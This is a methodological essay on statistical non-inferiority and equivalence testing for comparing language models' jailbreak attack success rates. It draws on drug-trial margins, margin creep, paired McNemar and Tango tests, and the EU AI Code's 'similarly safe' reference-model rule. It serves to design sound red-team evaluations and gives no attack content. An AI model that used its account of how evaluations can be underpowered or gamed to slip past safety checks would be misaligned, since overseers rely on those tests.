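The scaffolds were non-inferior in eight of the 12 cases, but a reader who saw only "4 of 12 equivalent" might think that they did damage in the eight that were not equivalent.

In one of the two non-inferior cases, map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.24 points, which was far from significant. This near-zero average did not establish equivalence, because the 90% interval ran from 1.54 points worse to 2.07 points better, exceeding the 2-point margin by 0.07 points. Some individual models also changed far more than the average, with the score of Claude Opus 4.6 falling by 16.8 points and that of Llama 4 rising by 18.8.

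Passing an equivalence test shows equivalence only on the quantity tested. The multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to asking the model directly when averaged over the four benchmarks, but it was 7.6 points less safe on the bias questions and 4.1 points better on truthfulness. Similarly, two models could be equivalent on average over 20 jailbreak techniques even if one were far weaker against a particular technique.

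### When the outputs barely change

Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a small draft model propose the next few words, which the main model then checks. The concern is that an unsafe draft model could make the main model's answers less safe. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the main model's scores with and without the draft model, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed the TOST equivalence test with a 3-point margin.

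The two failures are odd, because both versions had answered every question correctly and the observed difference was exactly zero. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as it did for R1's 50 breaks out of 50, and the test can't be used. The smaller of the two question sets had 200 questions. If one version's true error rate were at least 3 points higher than the other's, it would be at least 3%, and the chance of no errors on 200 independent questions would be at most 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Both comparisons should therefore have counted as equivalent.

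The 25 passes are plausible even though some of the tests used only 100 prompts, because both versions received the same prompts and usually gave the same output. At the 79% refusal rate of one of the models, two independent samples of 100 would give a 90% interval of about 9.5 points either side of the estimated difference, too wide for a 3-point margin. But under strict checking of the draft, 90.66% of the paired outputs were identical to the last character, and only ten of the 267 pairs that differed had different safety scores. With so few changes, the difference between the versions can be precise even though each version's own rate is not. Two different models will rarely agree this closely, so a jailbreak comparison can't count on the same precision.

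A later experiment in the paper is less convincing. It changed the numerical format that the models used for their calculations, which altered far more of the outputs. One jailbreak score rose by 2.7 points, and Kadadekar marked the comparison as a pass at 3 points. Showing equivalence at that margin would require a standard error below about 0.18 points. Even if every changed score had moved in the same direction, that would take nearly 8,000 paired prompts, and the experiment had only 4,006 samples for each pair of models. Most likely, the check compared the observed difference with the margin and ignored the confidence interval. A check like that could pass with only ten prompts, which is too few to show equivalence.

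### Equivalent within what?

Whether two results count as equivalent also depends heavily on the margin. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same types of puzzle in English and Korean and set a margin of 10 points. All 12 models were equivalent across the two languages. On three types with exactly matched puzzles, four models still showed statistically significant differences, of up to 4.8 points. Choi and colleagues describe these results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" and caution that equivalence doesn't mean equal accuracy.

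Their margin matches the width of the accuracy bands they used to define easy, medium and hard puzzles, so it suits their purpose. At a 3-point margin, the naive formula would classify only two of the 12 models as equivalent across languages. In a jailbreak test, a 10-point margin would count a candidate with a jailbreak success rate of nearly 15% as equivalent to a reference model with a rate of 5%. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim of equivalence unless it includes the margin.

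### Who has to prove what

A critic who claims that the candidate is less robust has to reject the hypothesis of no difference, while a developer who claims that it is no less robust has to reject the hypothesis that it is worse by at least the margin. If neither succeeds, the comparison is undecided, and neither can count the other's failure as support.

Treating a non-significant difference as proof of equal robustness confuses what Gringras calls "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm", and it favors developers who run small tests. Suppose the reference model's true attack success rate is 5% and the candidate's is 10%. With 100 independent attacks on each model, a test for a difference would be non-significant about 73% of the time, so a developer could usually claim equal robustness for a model that breaks twice as often. With a non-inferiority test at a 3-point margin, the chance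 of wrongly passing a candidate that is at least 3 points worse is about 5% at most, however few attacks the developer runs.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer means that a candidate that is no less robust can still fail for lack of data. If both true rates were 5%, a test with 500 attacks per model would fail to show non-inferiority at a 3-point margin about 30% of the time. The developer can reduce that risk by running more attacks. With 2,000 per model, it falls below 1% if the attacks are independent. Outsiders who might want to challenge the claim often have less access to the model and less money, so it seems reasonable to ask the developer for the evidence.

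A critic can also have too little to prove, because with enough attacks even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. To argue against using the candidate, a critic should show that the loss exceeds the margin, which means rejecting d ≤ M rather than d ≤ 0.

### Do equivalence tests need less data?

Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, suggest that the developer has the lighter burden. They designed an audit for British Columbia's cancer registry, where language models sort pathology reports and human experts check a sample. They chose an equivalence design partly because such trials "typically require smaller sample sizes" than superiority trials, which look for a difference. The reason they give is that an equivalence trial deals with differences within a set margin rather than any difference.

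An equivalence trial usually needs a larger sample than a superiority trial. Researchers planning either one have to choose a difference, and the smaller it is, the more data they need. In an equivalence trial, this difference is the margin, which has to be small enough for people to tolerate a loss of nearly that size. In a superiority trial, it is the difference researchers want to be able to detect, which is typically large enough to be worth having. The margin is therefore usually the smaller of the two.

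In the formula that Gondara and colleagues use for the registry, the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Their 2-point margin required 1,506 reports. A 1-point margin would require about 6,000, while the same formula gives 241 for a 5-point difference. At the usual 80% power, an equivalence trial needs about 9% more data than a superiority trial even when its margin equals the difference the superiority trial is meant to detect, because both one-sided tests have to succeed.

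The wording of their hypotheses also encourages the shortcut. Their null hypothesis is that experts and models have "statistically significantly different performance" by at least the margin, and the alternative is that no such difference is detectable. But significance is a property of a sample, and a hypothesis should be about the true difference. As worded, the alternative would seem to hold whenever an audit was too small to detect anything. The null hypothesis should be that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. If the registry only wants to know that the models are not much worse than its experts, it can test for non-inferiority, which considers only one direction.

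## How large a difference should count

The invented comparison was undecided with a 3-point margin, but with a 4-point margin the same 2,000 attacks would have shown that the candidate is non-inferior. Testers therefore need a reason for their choice of margin that doesn't depend on the verdict they hope for. Drug regulators have long had to find such reasons.

### Margins in drug trials

Researchers can't ethically give heart attack patients a placebo when an effective drug exists, so they compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that it isn't much worse. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins for such trials. M1 is the existing drug's entire assumed effect in the trial, relative to a placebo. If the new drug is worse by less than M1, it must have some effect. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect,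 and it can't be larger than M1.

The guidance gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. In earlier placebo trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval starting at 2.1. The cautious figure of 2.1 points became M1. A new drug had to keep at least half the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved the drug.

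M1 comes from data, but M2 is a judgement. Trials of heart drugs usually set M2 to preserve half of the effect. Antibiotic trials, where the effects are much larger, usually set it at 10 to 15 points. In its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, called the choice of M2 subjective and proposed that meeting M1 should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the drug industry had similar complaints, but the final version gave no new definition.

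### A placebo for jailbreak tests

The closest thing to a placebo in jailbreak testing is a version of the reference model without safeguards. Suppose 90% of the 2,000 attacks break this version, compared with 5% for the normal one. The safeguards then have an effect of 85 points, and the naive 95% interval has a lower bound of about 83. Requiring a candidate to preserve half of that lower bound would give a margin of nearly 42 points, so a candidate with an attack success rate of 46% could count as non-inferior.

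No company would accept that, so testers can't set a sensible margin by preserving a fixed share of the effect. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) likewise states that a drug's large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. EFSPI's proposal would work even less well here, because a candidate could meet M1 with almost no safeguards.

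M1 is still useful as an upper limit on the margin. Suppose most of the attacks garble the request so badly that even the unprotected version gives useful help only 8% of the time. If the safeguards lower that rate by only 3 points in this test, a candidate that had lost nearly all of that protection could still pass with a 3-point margin.

For drugs, M1 is valid only if the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which is called the constancy assumption. This assumption can fail as medicine improves. Deaths in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials were falling over time, so the drug's benefit in percentage points would have shrunk even if it still prevented the same share of deaths.

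Jailbreak testers can mostly avoid this assumption by running the same attacks on the candidate, the reference model and an unprotected version in the same week. The European Medicines Agency considers the equivalent three-arm trial the best design scientifically, though often hard to justify ethically because it includes a placebo. Jailbreak testers have no ethical reason to leave out the unprotected version, which serves as their placebo. But outsiders may not have access to one. Testers also depend on constancy if they reuse an old attack success rate for the reference model, because attackers may have found better techniques since.

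### Tests that can't tell models apart

Suppose the testers use only old techniques that both developers have trained their models to resist. Of 2,000 attacks, four break the reference model and six break the candidate. The naive 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so the models count as equivalent even at a 1-point margin. But the candidate could be far weaker against techniques that work.

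Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference of a specified size. The FDA warns that a finding that two drugs are similar can mean that both worked or that neither did. Trials of treatments for depression, anxiety and insomnia often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebos, so a non-inferiority trial of such a treatment may be uninformative.

An attack that is too strong also hides the difference between two models. If attackers get so many tries that every request eventually succeeds against both models, both success rates are 100% and the difference is zero. Cisco's comparison was close to this limit, with rates of 100% for DeepSeek R1 and 96% for Llama 3.1.

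Careless testing can also hide a difference. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 9%, but 40% of the calls to each model fail and the testers' software counts them as refusals. The measured rates are then 3% and 5.4%, so a candidate that is 4 points worse appears only 2.4 points worse. With enough attacks, it will pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. The same mistake would make it harder for a critic to show that the candidate is worse.

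Testers can check for these problems by including a control model they already know is less robust. If the attacks rarely break an unprotected model, they are too weak. But breaking it 90% of the time doesn't show that the test can detect a 3-point gap between two well-protected models. A better control is an older release that previous tests found to be a few points worse than the reference model. If the new test can't detect that gap, a finding that the candidate is equivalent to the reference means little.

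### Points, ratios and odds ratios

A margin of 2 percentage points allows a 5% attack success rate to rise to 7%, but it allows a 1% rate to triple. Testers can instead set the margin as a ratio of the two rates or as an odds ratio. The odds of a break are p/(1 − p), where p is the attack success rate, and the odds ratio is the candidate's odds divided by the reference model's. The three margins below agree when the reference model's rate is 5%. For other reference rates, the table shows the candidate's rate at each margin.

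| Reference rate | Margin of 2 points | Ratio of 1.4 | Odds ratio of 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 50% | 52% | 70% | 58.8% |
| 90% | 92% | impossible (126%) | 92.8% |

At low rates, the ratio and the odds ratio are nearly the same. At high rates, a fixed ratio can require a rate above 100%, which is impossible. The ratio also depends on whether testers count breaks or successful resistance. Going from 5% to 7% multiplies breaks by 1.4 but reduces successful resistance by only about 2%, from 95% to 93%. The odds ratio avoids both problems, though few readers find it intuitive.

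The choice of margin can change the conclusion. In the invented comparison, the naive 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.09 to 1.80. A company that would tolerate anything less than a doubling could call the candidate non-inferior, while one with a 3-point margin could not. At a baseline of 5%, the doubling limit is looser because it allows a loss of up to 5 points.

The FDA notes that relative effects have generally been more stable than absolute ones in trials with outcomes such as death, so it used a ratio for tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug. The existing drug, alteplase, reduced the death rate to at most 0.78 times the rate on placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase's death rate had to be below 0.89 times the placebo rate, which is 0.89/0.78, or 1.14, times alteplase's. The upper limit on the ratio of the two drugs' death rates in the trial was 1.104, and the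 FDA approved tenecteplase.

Jailbreak results are not as stable. In Conley and Chang's tests, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.55 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.5's on single messages and 13.5 points higher on attacks over several turns. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.25 to 2.2, and the odds ratio from 1.26 to 2.6. A margin chosen for one kind of attack therefore has to be justified again for the other, whether it is set as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

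Repeated tries change all three measures even when the models stay the same. In this example, each independent try of any request has a 1% chance of breaking the reference model and a 2% chance of breaking the candidate.

| Tries per request | Reference | Candidate | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
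| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | about 26,000 |

With a 3-point margin, the candidate is non-inferior on one try, far outside the margin on 100 tries, and non-inferior again on 1,000. By 1,000 tries the test has lost its assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect a difference in robustness, and the very large odds ratio reflects a difference of about 0.004 points. A margin therefore only makes sense if the estimand specifies the number of tries.

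For most decisions, percentage points are the best scale because the number of extra harmful answers equals the difference in rates multiplied by the number of attempts. When the reference model's rate is very low, testers can add a limit on the ratio and require the candidate to meet both. With a margin of 2 points and a ratio limit of 1.5, the candidate's rate would have to stay below 1.5% if the reference model's rate is 1%, and below 7% if it is 5%.

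### Reasons for choosing a margin

An attack success rate is more like the rate of a side effect than a cure rate. The FDA's guidance doesn't cover comparisons of safety, but the European Medicines Agency's draft does, and it bases the margin on a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk. The equivalent for a jailbreak test is to estimate the expected harm. Suppose a company expects 100,000 jailbreak attempts a month and would accept at most 500 extra breaks. Its margin is 500/100,000, or 0.5 percentage points. A 2-point margin would allow up to 2,000 extra breaks, or one for every 50 attempts. Gringras uses the same kind of figure, the "number needed to harm", to explain the 7.3-point loss of safety with the map-reduce scaffold. The number is 14, or one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions.

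The main objection is that companies rarely know these inputs well. Their users may attack differently from the testers, and an insulting poem and help with a weapon each count as one break. Separate margins for different kinds of harm would deal with the second problem but not the first.

Testers could also set the margin at the point where attacks take noticeably less effort or risk. If each try is independent, an attacker needs 20 tries on average to jailbreak a model at a 5% success rate and about 14 at 7%. Saving six tries is unlikely to matter if the attempts are automated. This approach makes more sense for attacks that need hours of skilled human work or risk getting an account suspended.

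The variation in a model's own rate between repeat runs affects what a single run can detect, but it doesn't determine how large a difference people should accept. Even if the rate moves by about a point between runs, a 1-point difference between models can matter. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, while a true increase of 1 point still means 1,000 extra breaks per 100,000 attempts. Basing the margin on run-to-run variation would also give a noisier test a wider margin.

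Another argument for a wide margin is that a smaller one would make the test too large. The FDA partly accepts this, noting that heart trials rarely aim to preserve more than half of the effect because they would usually become infeasible. Under the European Medicines Agency's stricter draft, researchers who can't run a large enough trial should admit that they can't meet the standard instead of picking an arbitrary margin that they can meet. The stricter view suits automated jailbreak tests because an extra thousand attacks cost far less than an extra thousand patients.

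Finally, a company can base the margin on the decision it has to make. It might accept a larger loss of robustness if the candidate is much cheaper or refuses fewer harmless requests. The two regulators disagree on this too. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European draft rejects assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin and recommends testing them separately. Separate testing is the better rule for jailbreaks because the company gets the savings while other people may suffer the harm. The company can still decide that the savings are worth the loss, but it should do so openly after the test.

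Expected harm is the best of these grounds, even though its inputs are rough, because it is the only one based directly on how much damage a loss of robustness could do. If a company publishes the number of attempts it assumes and the number of extra successful jailbreaks it would accept, critics can also replace either figure with their own.

### Catastrophic misuse

The case for accepting no loss of robustness on requests about weapons capable of mass killing is that a single successful jailbreak could contribute to enormous and irreversible harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get such help, one successful jailbreak in a million leads to an attack, and an attack kills 100,000 people. A 2-point increase in the jailbreak success rate then means 20 more successful jailbreaks and an average of two more deaths a year. These figures are invented, and if one successful jailbreak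 in 10,000 led to an attack, the average would be 200 more deaths. Because the true figures are so uncertain, a calculation of expected harm can support almost any small margin.

Drug regulators accept that a new drug may be somewhat worse than the existing one, even when the outcome measured is death. The FDA generally demands a smaller margin (M2) for irreversible outcomes, but the reteplase trial only had to rule out an increase of about one death per 95 patients. Those patients could also benefit from the drug, whereas the victims of a weapon built with a new model's help would have gained nothing from the model.

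A margin of zero would require testers to show that the candidate is more robust than the reference model, not just equally robust. With a 95% interval, a candidate exactly as robust as the reference would fail 97.5% of the time, however many attacks the testers ran. If the true attack success rate were 5% for the reference and 4% for the candidate, they would need about 6,700 independent attacks per model for an 80% chance of showing the improvement.

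A very small margin avoids that logical problem but still needs a lot of data. If both models have a true rate of 0.1%, ruling out a loss of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 16,000 independent attacks per model for the same chance of success. The international guideline ICH E10, which the FDA cites, suggests looking for a different design when a margin is so small that the trial becomes impossibly large.

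For jailbreaks, one such design is an absolute limit on the candidate's jailbreak rate for the most dangerous requests, with every confirmed break investigated separately. A limit also addresses the possibility that the reference model may itself be too easy to break, which a comparison can't. How strict the limit should be depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere. If another available model gives the same dangerous help, extra breaks in the candidate add less risk.

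### How small losses add up

Suppose a company releases five new versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate 1 percentage point higher than the one before. The original has a rate of 5%, so the fifth new version has a rate of 10%. The company tests each version with 8,000 independent attacks per model and a 3-point margin. The table shows each version's chance of passing, judged by the 95% interval.

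| Version | True rate | Chance of passing against the previous version | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 | 7% | over 99% | 76% |
| 3 | 8% | over 99% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 9% | over 99% | nearly 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% | nearly 0% |

All five versions will probably pass against their predecessors, even though the company would never have accepted a 5-point loss in one step. This is margin creep, which drug researchers call biocreep. More data makes it worse, because each version becomes more likely to pass.

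The company can solve this by keeping the original model as a fixed reference. It has to preserve a working copy and rerun it against current attacks, since the model's old score may no longer reflect how easily people can break it. If the company can't keep the original, it can set an absolute limit on the attack success rate instead.

A permanently fixed reference allows later improvements to be lost. If one version cuts the rate from 5% to 1%, the next could return to 5% and still pass against the original. The company should therefore move the reference when a new version proves more robust, but never when it is merely non-inferior. The European Medicines Agency's draft applies similar reasoning to drugs, saying that the best available treatment is usually of most interest as the comparator for risk.

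### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code

European AI policy already uses comparisons with a reference model. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers the most advanced models and reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

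The reductions are substantial. Developers don't have to arrange independent external evaluations of a risk for which their model qualifies, according to the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, gave an example in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. If a developer trains three models together and shows that the largest is safe, it has very little left to do for the smaller two, provided they have similar safeguards.

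The European Commission (2025) text sets three conditions for each risk:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- No known differences, including differences in safeguards, could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk.

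The text doesn't define "negligible" or "material" numerically. The benchmarks in the second condition measure capabilities, with lower scores counting as safer, so this condition doesn't compare attack success rates. The third condition covers jailbreak robustness as part of the safeguards. But it refers to known differences, and a developer that runs a weak jailbreak test, or none, may not know of any.

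The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". A wider safety margin makes a test harder to pass, whereas a wider non-inferiority margin makes it easier. For example, a developer that would accept a 3-point loss but wanted a 1-point safety margin would have to show that the loss was below 2 points. The Code doesn't say how wide the safety margin should be either. Its glossary mentions large enough samples and statistical power as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it gives no figures for them.

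The Code limits margin creep. A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with the developer judging its risks acceptable. A model that skipped parts of that assessment because it was "similarly safe" therefore shouldn't qualify as the next reference. A newer, less robust model can still qualify if it completes the full assessment and meets the developer's criteria for acceptable risk. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

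### Margins chosen after the results

A tester who sees that the interval ends at 3.5 points can announce a 4-point margin and declare the candidate non-inferior. Any result can be made to pass this way. Even the candidate with 220 breaks, whose interval ran up to 7.7 points, would pass with a margin of 8. A margin chosen after seeing the result gives no protection against approving a bad model, so testers should register it beforehand. The European Medicines Agency's draft strongly discourages setting or changing margins after a trial because researchers can rarely prove that the data didn't influence the choice.

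A threshold set after seeing some of the data can still be useful if researchers disclose this and then test the threshold on new data. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version of an AI judge replaces an older one. They disclosed that they had set the thresholds for their proposed check after seeing some of the data, then froze those thresholds and applied them to two later pairs of judges. Jailbreak testers who didn't register a margin in advance could likewise choose one, state their reason, and apply it to a fresh set of attacks.

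If a margin is fixed in advance without a rationale, readers can't tell why a loss just below it would be acceptable. Testers without a good rationale can instead publish the smallest margin their data support. In the invented comparison, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.47 points, so the data would show non-inferiority at any margin above that. The result would be useful to a company willing to accept a 5-point loss but not to one with a limit of 2 points.

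Zhang and Yang report their null results along with how large an effect they could have missed. When they gave both versions of a judge the same background facts, the gap between the versions' scores shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Equivalence testing excluded effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more.

The tightest margin describes what the data rule out, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining possible loss is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency's draft also cautions against drawing conclusions from the observed interval instead of the registered margin. This amounts to testing ever smaller margins until one fails, which can raise the false-positive rate when a trial has further outcomes to test. A single jailbreak comparison doesn't have that problem, but a report that gives a separate bound for each of 20 techniques might.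 If it highlights only the tightest bound, the candidate will look better than it should.

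## How many attacks are needed when attacks are independent

Once testers have fixed a margin, they can calculate in advance how many attacks they need to send. They have to choose a significance level and a power, and guess the two models' true attack success rates.

The formulas below are for independent attacks. Attacks that share a technique usually aren't independent, and the number required is then multiplied by the design effect, which can be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly scored a small model on samples of 100 maths problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10.

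### Detecting a difference

Let p_R and p_C be the true attack success rates of the reference and candidate models, δ the true difference p_C − p_R, and n the number of attacks sent to each model. If the two models face separate samples of attacks, the standard error of the observed difference is

SE = √([p_R(1 − p_R) + p_C(1 − p_C)] / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would pass that threshold only about half the time. For 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value. So δ must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

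n = (zα + zβ)² × [p_R(1 − p_R) + p_C(1 − p_C)] / δ²

zα is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and zβ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. The squared sum of zα and zβ is therefore 7.85 for 80% power or 10.51 for 90%. For rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 432 attacks per model for 80% power.

| True rates | Attacks per model, 80% power | Attacks per model, 90% power | Expected breaks, both models, at 80% power |
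|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 263 | 59 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 578 | 65 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,315 | 3,100 | 69 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,209 | 2,958 | 265 |

Detecting a doubling takes about 60 to 70 breaks in total, however rare breaks are. The first three rows all describe a doubling, and from the first to the third the number of attacks rises twelvefold while the number of breaks hardly changes. A published comparison that reports a doubled rate from 20 breaks across both models was probably too small.

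The same formula applies to existing tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) used 250 attacks per model. With that many, testers have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of about 12%, but they will often miss smaller gaps.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports this limit for each comparison, calculated as 2.8 standard errors. The study tested whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow topic) changes how a model behaves. In one test, which used 35 HarmBench requests, the smallest detectable shift ranged from 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, one model's compliance with harmful requests rose 8.5 points, from 12.9% to 21.4%, which Kaplan rightly treats as within the noise. Detecting a rise of that size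 would take about 305 requests per version, according to the unpaired formula. Many developers would want to know about such a rise, so a test with 35 requests offers little reassurance.

### Showing non-inferiority

For non-inferiority, what matters is the distance between the true difference and the margin M, so (M − δ)² replaces δ² in the formula:

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p_R(1 − p_R) + p_C(1 − p_C)] / (M − δ)²

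If the models are equally robust, δ is zero. The figures below use the stricter rule, which requires the whole 95% interval to lie below the margin. Under the 90% rule, zα is 1.645 and each figure at 80% power falls by about 21%.

| True rate of both models | Margin | Attacks per model, 80% power | Attacks per model, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 565 | 757 |
| 10% | 2 points | 3,532 | 4,728 |
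| 5% | 3 points | 828 | 1,109 |
| 1% | 1 point | 1,554 | 2,080 |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the models are equally robust. With a reference rate of 5%, a 3-point margin and 80% power, testers need 828 attacks per model if the candidate's rate is also 5%, 2,039 if it is 6%, and 8,838 if it is 7%. If the candidate is better, at 4%, 421 are enough. A developer who expects the candidate to be slightly less robust should size the test for that difference, since a test sized for equal rates will probably be inconclusive.

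Guessing too low a rate for the reference model can also leave a test with too few attacks. If both models' true rates are 10% instead of the assumed 5%, the 828 attacks give only a 53% chance of showing non-inferiority, and the testers should have sent 1,570. When earlier results are vague, it is safer to plan with the highest plausible rate below 50%.

### Sending the same attacks to both models

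The two models in the invented comparison faced the same 2,000 attacks, so the testers can look at each attack's pair of outcomes.

| | Breaks the candidate | Doesn't break the candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the reference | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Doesn't break the reference | 80 | 1,820 | 1,900 |
| Total | 140 | 1,860 | 2,000 |

An attack is discordant if it breaks one model but not the other. There are 120 discordant attacks here, or 6% of the total. If ψ is the discordant share and d the observed difference, the standard error of a paired comparison is

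SE = √((ψ − d²) / n) = √((0.06 − 0.0004) / 2,000) = 0.55 points

The naive calculation gave 0.75 points. The 95% interval narrows from 0.5–3.5 points to 0.9–3.1 points. The testers would need 89% more attacks per model to get the same precision from separate samples.

Pairing helps because the two models tend to break on the same attacks. If their outcomes were unrelated, only about seven attacks would break both models, but 60 did. The correlation between the two models' results is 0.48. A sample that happens to contain unusually effective attacks raises both rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of that shared error. Miller recommends publishing this correlation with the two standard errors so that readers can calculate the paired standard error.

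The correlation could also be negative, in which case pairing may increase the variance, as Bowyer and colleagues note. This might happen if testers had developed half of their techniques against one model and half against the other. The paired calculation would still be correct, and the naive interval would be too narrow.

### McNemar's test

If the two models were equally robust, the 120 discordant attacks would behave like tosses of a fair coin, each as likely to break one model as the other. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 40 under that assumption. Its usual form divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives (80 − 40)/√120 = 3.65 and a p-value of about 0.0003, compared with 0.008 for the unpaired test. The test excludes the 1,880 attacks that had the same outcome on both models because they don't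 favour either one.

When discordant attacks are few, testers can use exact coin-toss probabilities instead. But Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version is too cautious. They calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, and it never exceeded 3.7%, although the test is meant to allow 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of splits exactly as uneven as the observed one. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios, and it detects real differences more often than the exact version.

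Choosing between the exact p-value and the mid-p value can determine whether a result is significant at the 5% level. In one medical example, 16 patients improved after treatment and six got worse, which gives an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035.

Software doesn't always follow this advice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected version above that. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against both. The choice hardly matters with 120 discordant attacks, but with 22 it could hide a real loss of robustness.

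### Planning a paired test

For a paired test, testers replace the bracket in either sample-size formula with ψ − δ². They have to guess the discordant share, but it has limits. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives them for two medical tests performed on the same patients. In the notation used here, ψ lies between |δ| and p_R + p_C − 2p_R·p_C. At the lower limit, every attack that breaks the more robust model also breaks the other. At the upper limit, the outcomes are unrelated and pairing brings no gain. For rates of 5% and 7%, the numbers are:

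| Discordant share | Attacks, 80% power | Attacks, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (lower limit) | 385 | 515 |
| 6% (as in the invented comparison) | 1,169 | 1,566 |
| 11.3% (upper limit) | 2,209 | 2,958 |

A more elaborate formula in the same medical paper, credited to Miettinen and colleagues, gives 1,147 attacks for the middle row at 80% power. The results differ far less between the two formulas than between rows, so a small pilot test to estimate the discordant share helps more than a better formula.

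Miller calculates in a similar way that an ordinary benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and therefore recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. However, the calculation uses the wrong variance for the difference between the two models' scores. Each score has a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the difference has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but the paper uses 1/9. With the correct variance, about 727 questions are enough. The recommended 1,000 is more than enough for that example, but 1,000 attacks would be too few for many comparisons of models that are rarely jailbroken.

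Outsiders can pair results only if testers publish the outcome of every attack. Chandrahas compared nine models on a general-knowledge benchmark but had only their total scores, and so had to use a weaker unpaired test.

### Paired tests against a margin

McNemar's test can't establish non-inferiority because its null hypothesis is a difference of zero. For a margin, testers can use a method that Tango published in 1998. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives its formulas. Let b be the number of attacks that break only the candidate and c the number that break only the reference. The test statistic is

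T = (b − c − nM) / √(n[2q + M(1 − M)])

The numerator compares the observed surplus of candidate breaks with the surplus expected if the candidate were worse by exactly M. The denominator is the standard error of that surplus, calculated as if this were true. It needs q, the best estimate of the share of attacks that would break only the reference under that assumption:

q = (√(B² − 4AC) − B) / 2A

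with A = 2n, B = (2n − b + c)M − b − c, and C = −cM(1 − M).

In the invented comparison, b is 80, c is 40 and n is 2,000. With a 3-point margin, q is 1.72%, slightly below the observed 2%. The numerator is 40 − 60 = −20 and the denominator is 11.27, so T is −1.77 and the one-sided p-value is 0.038.

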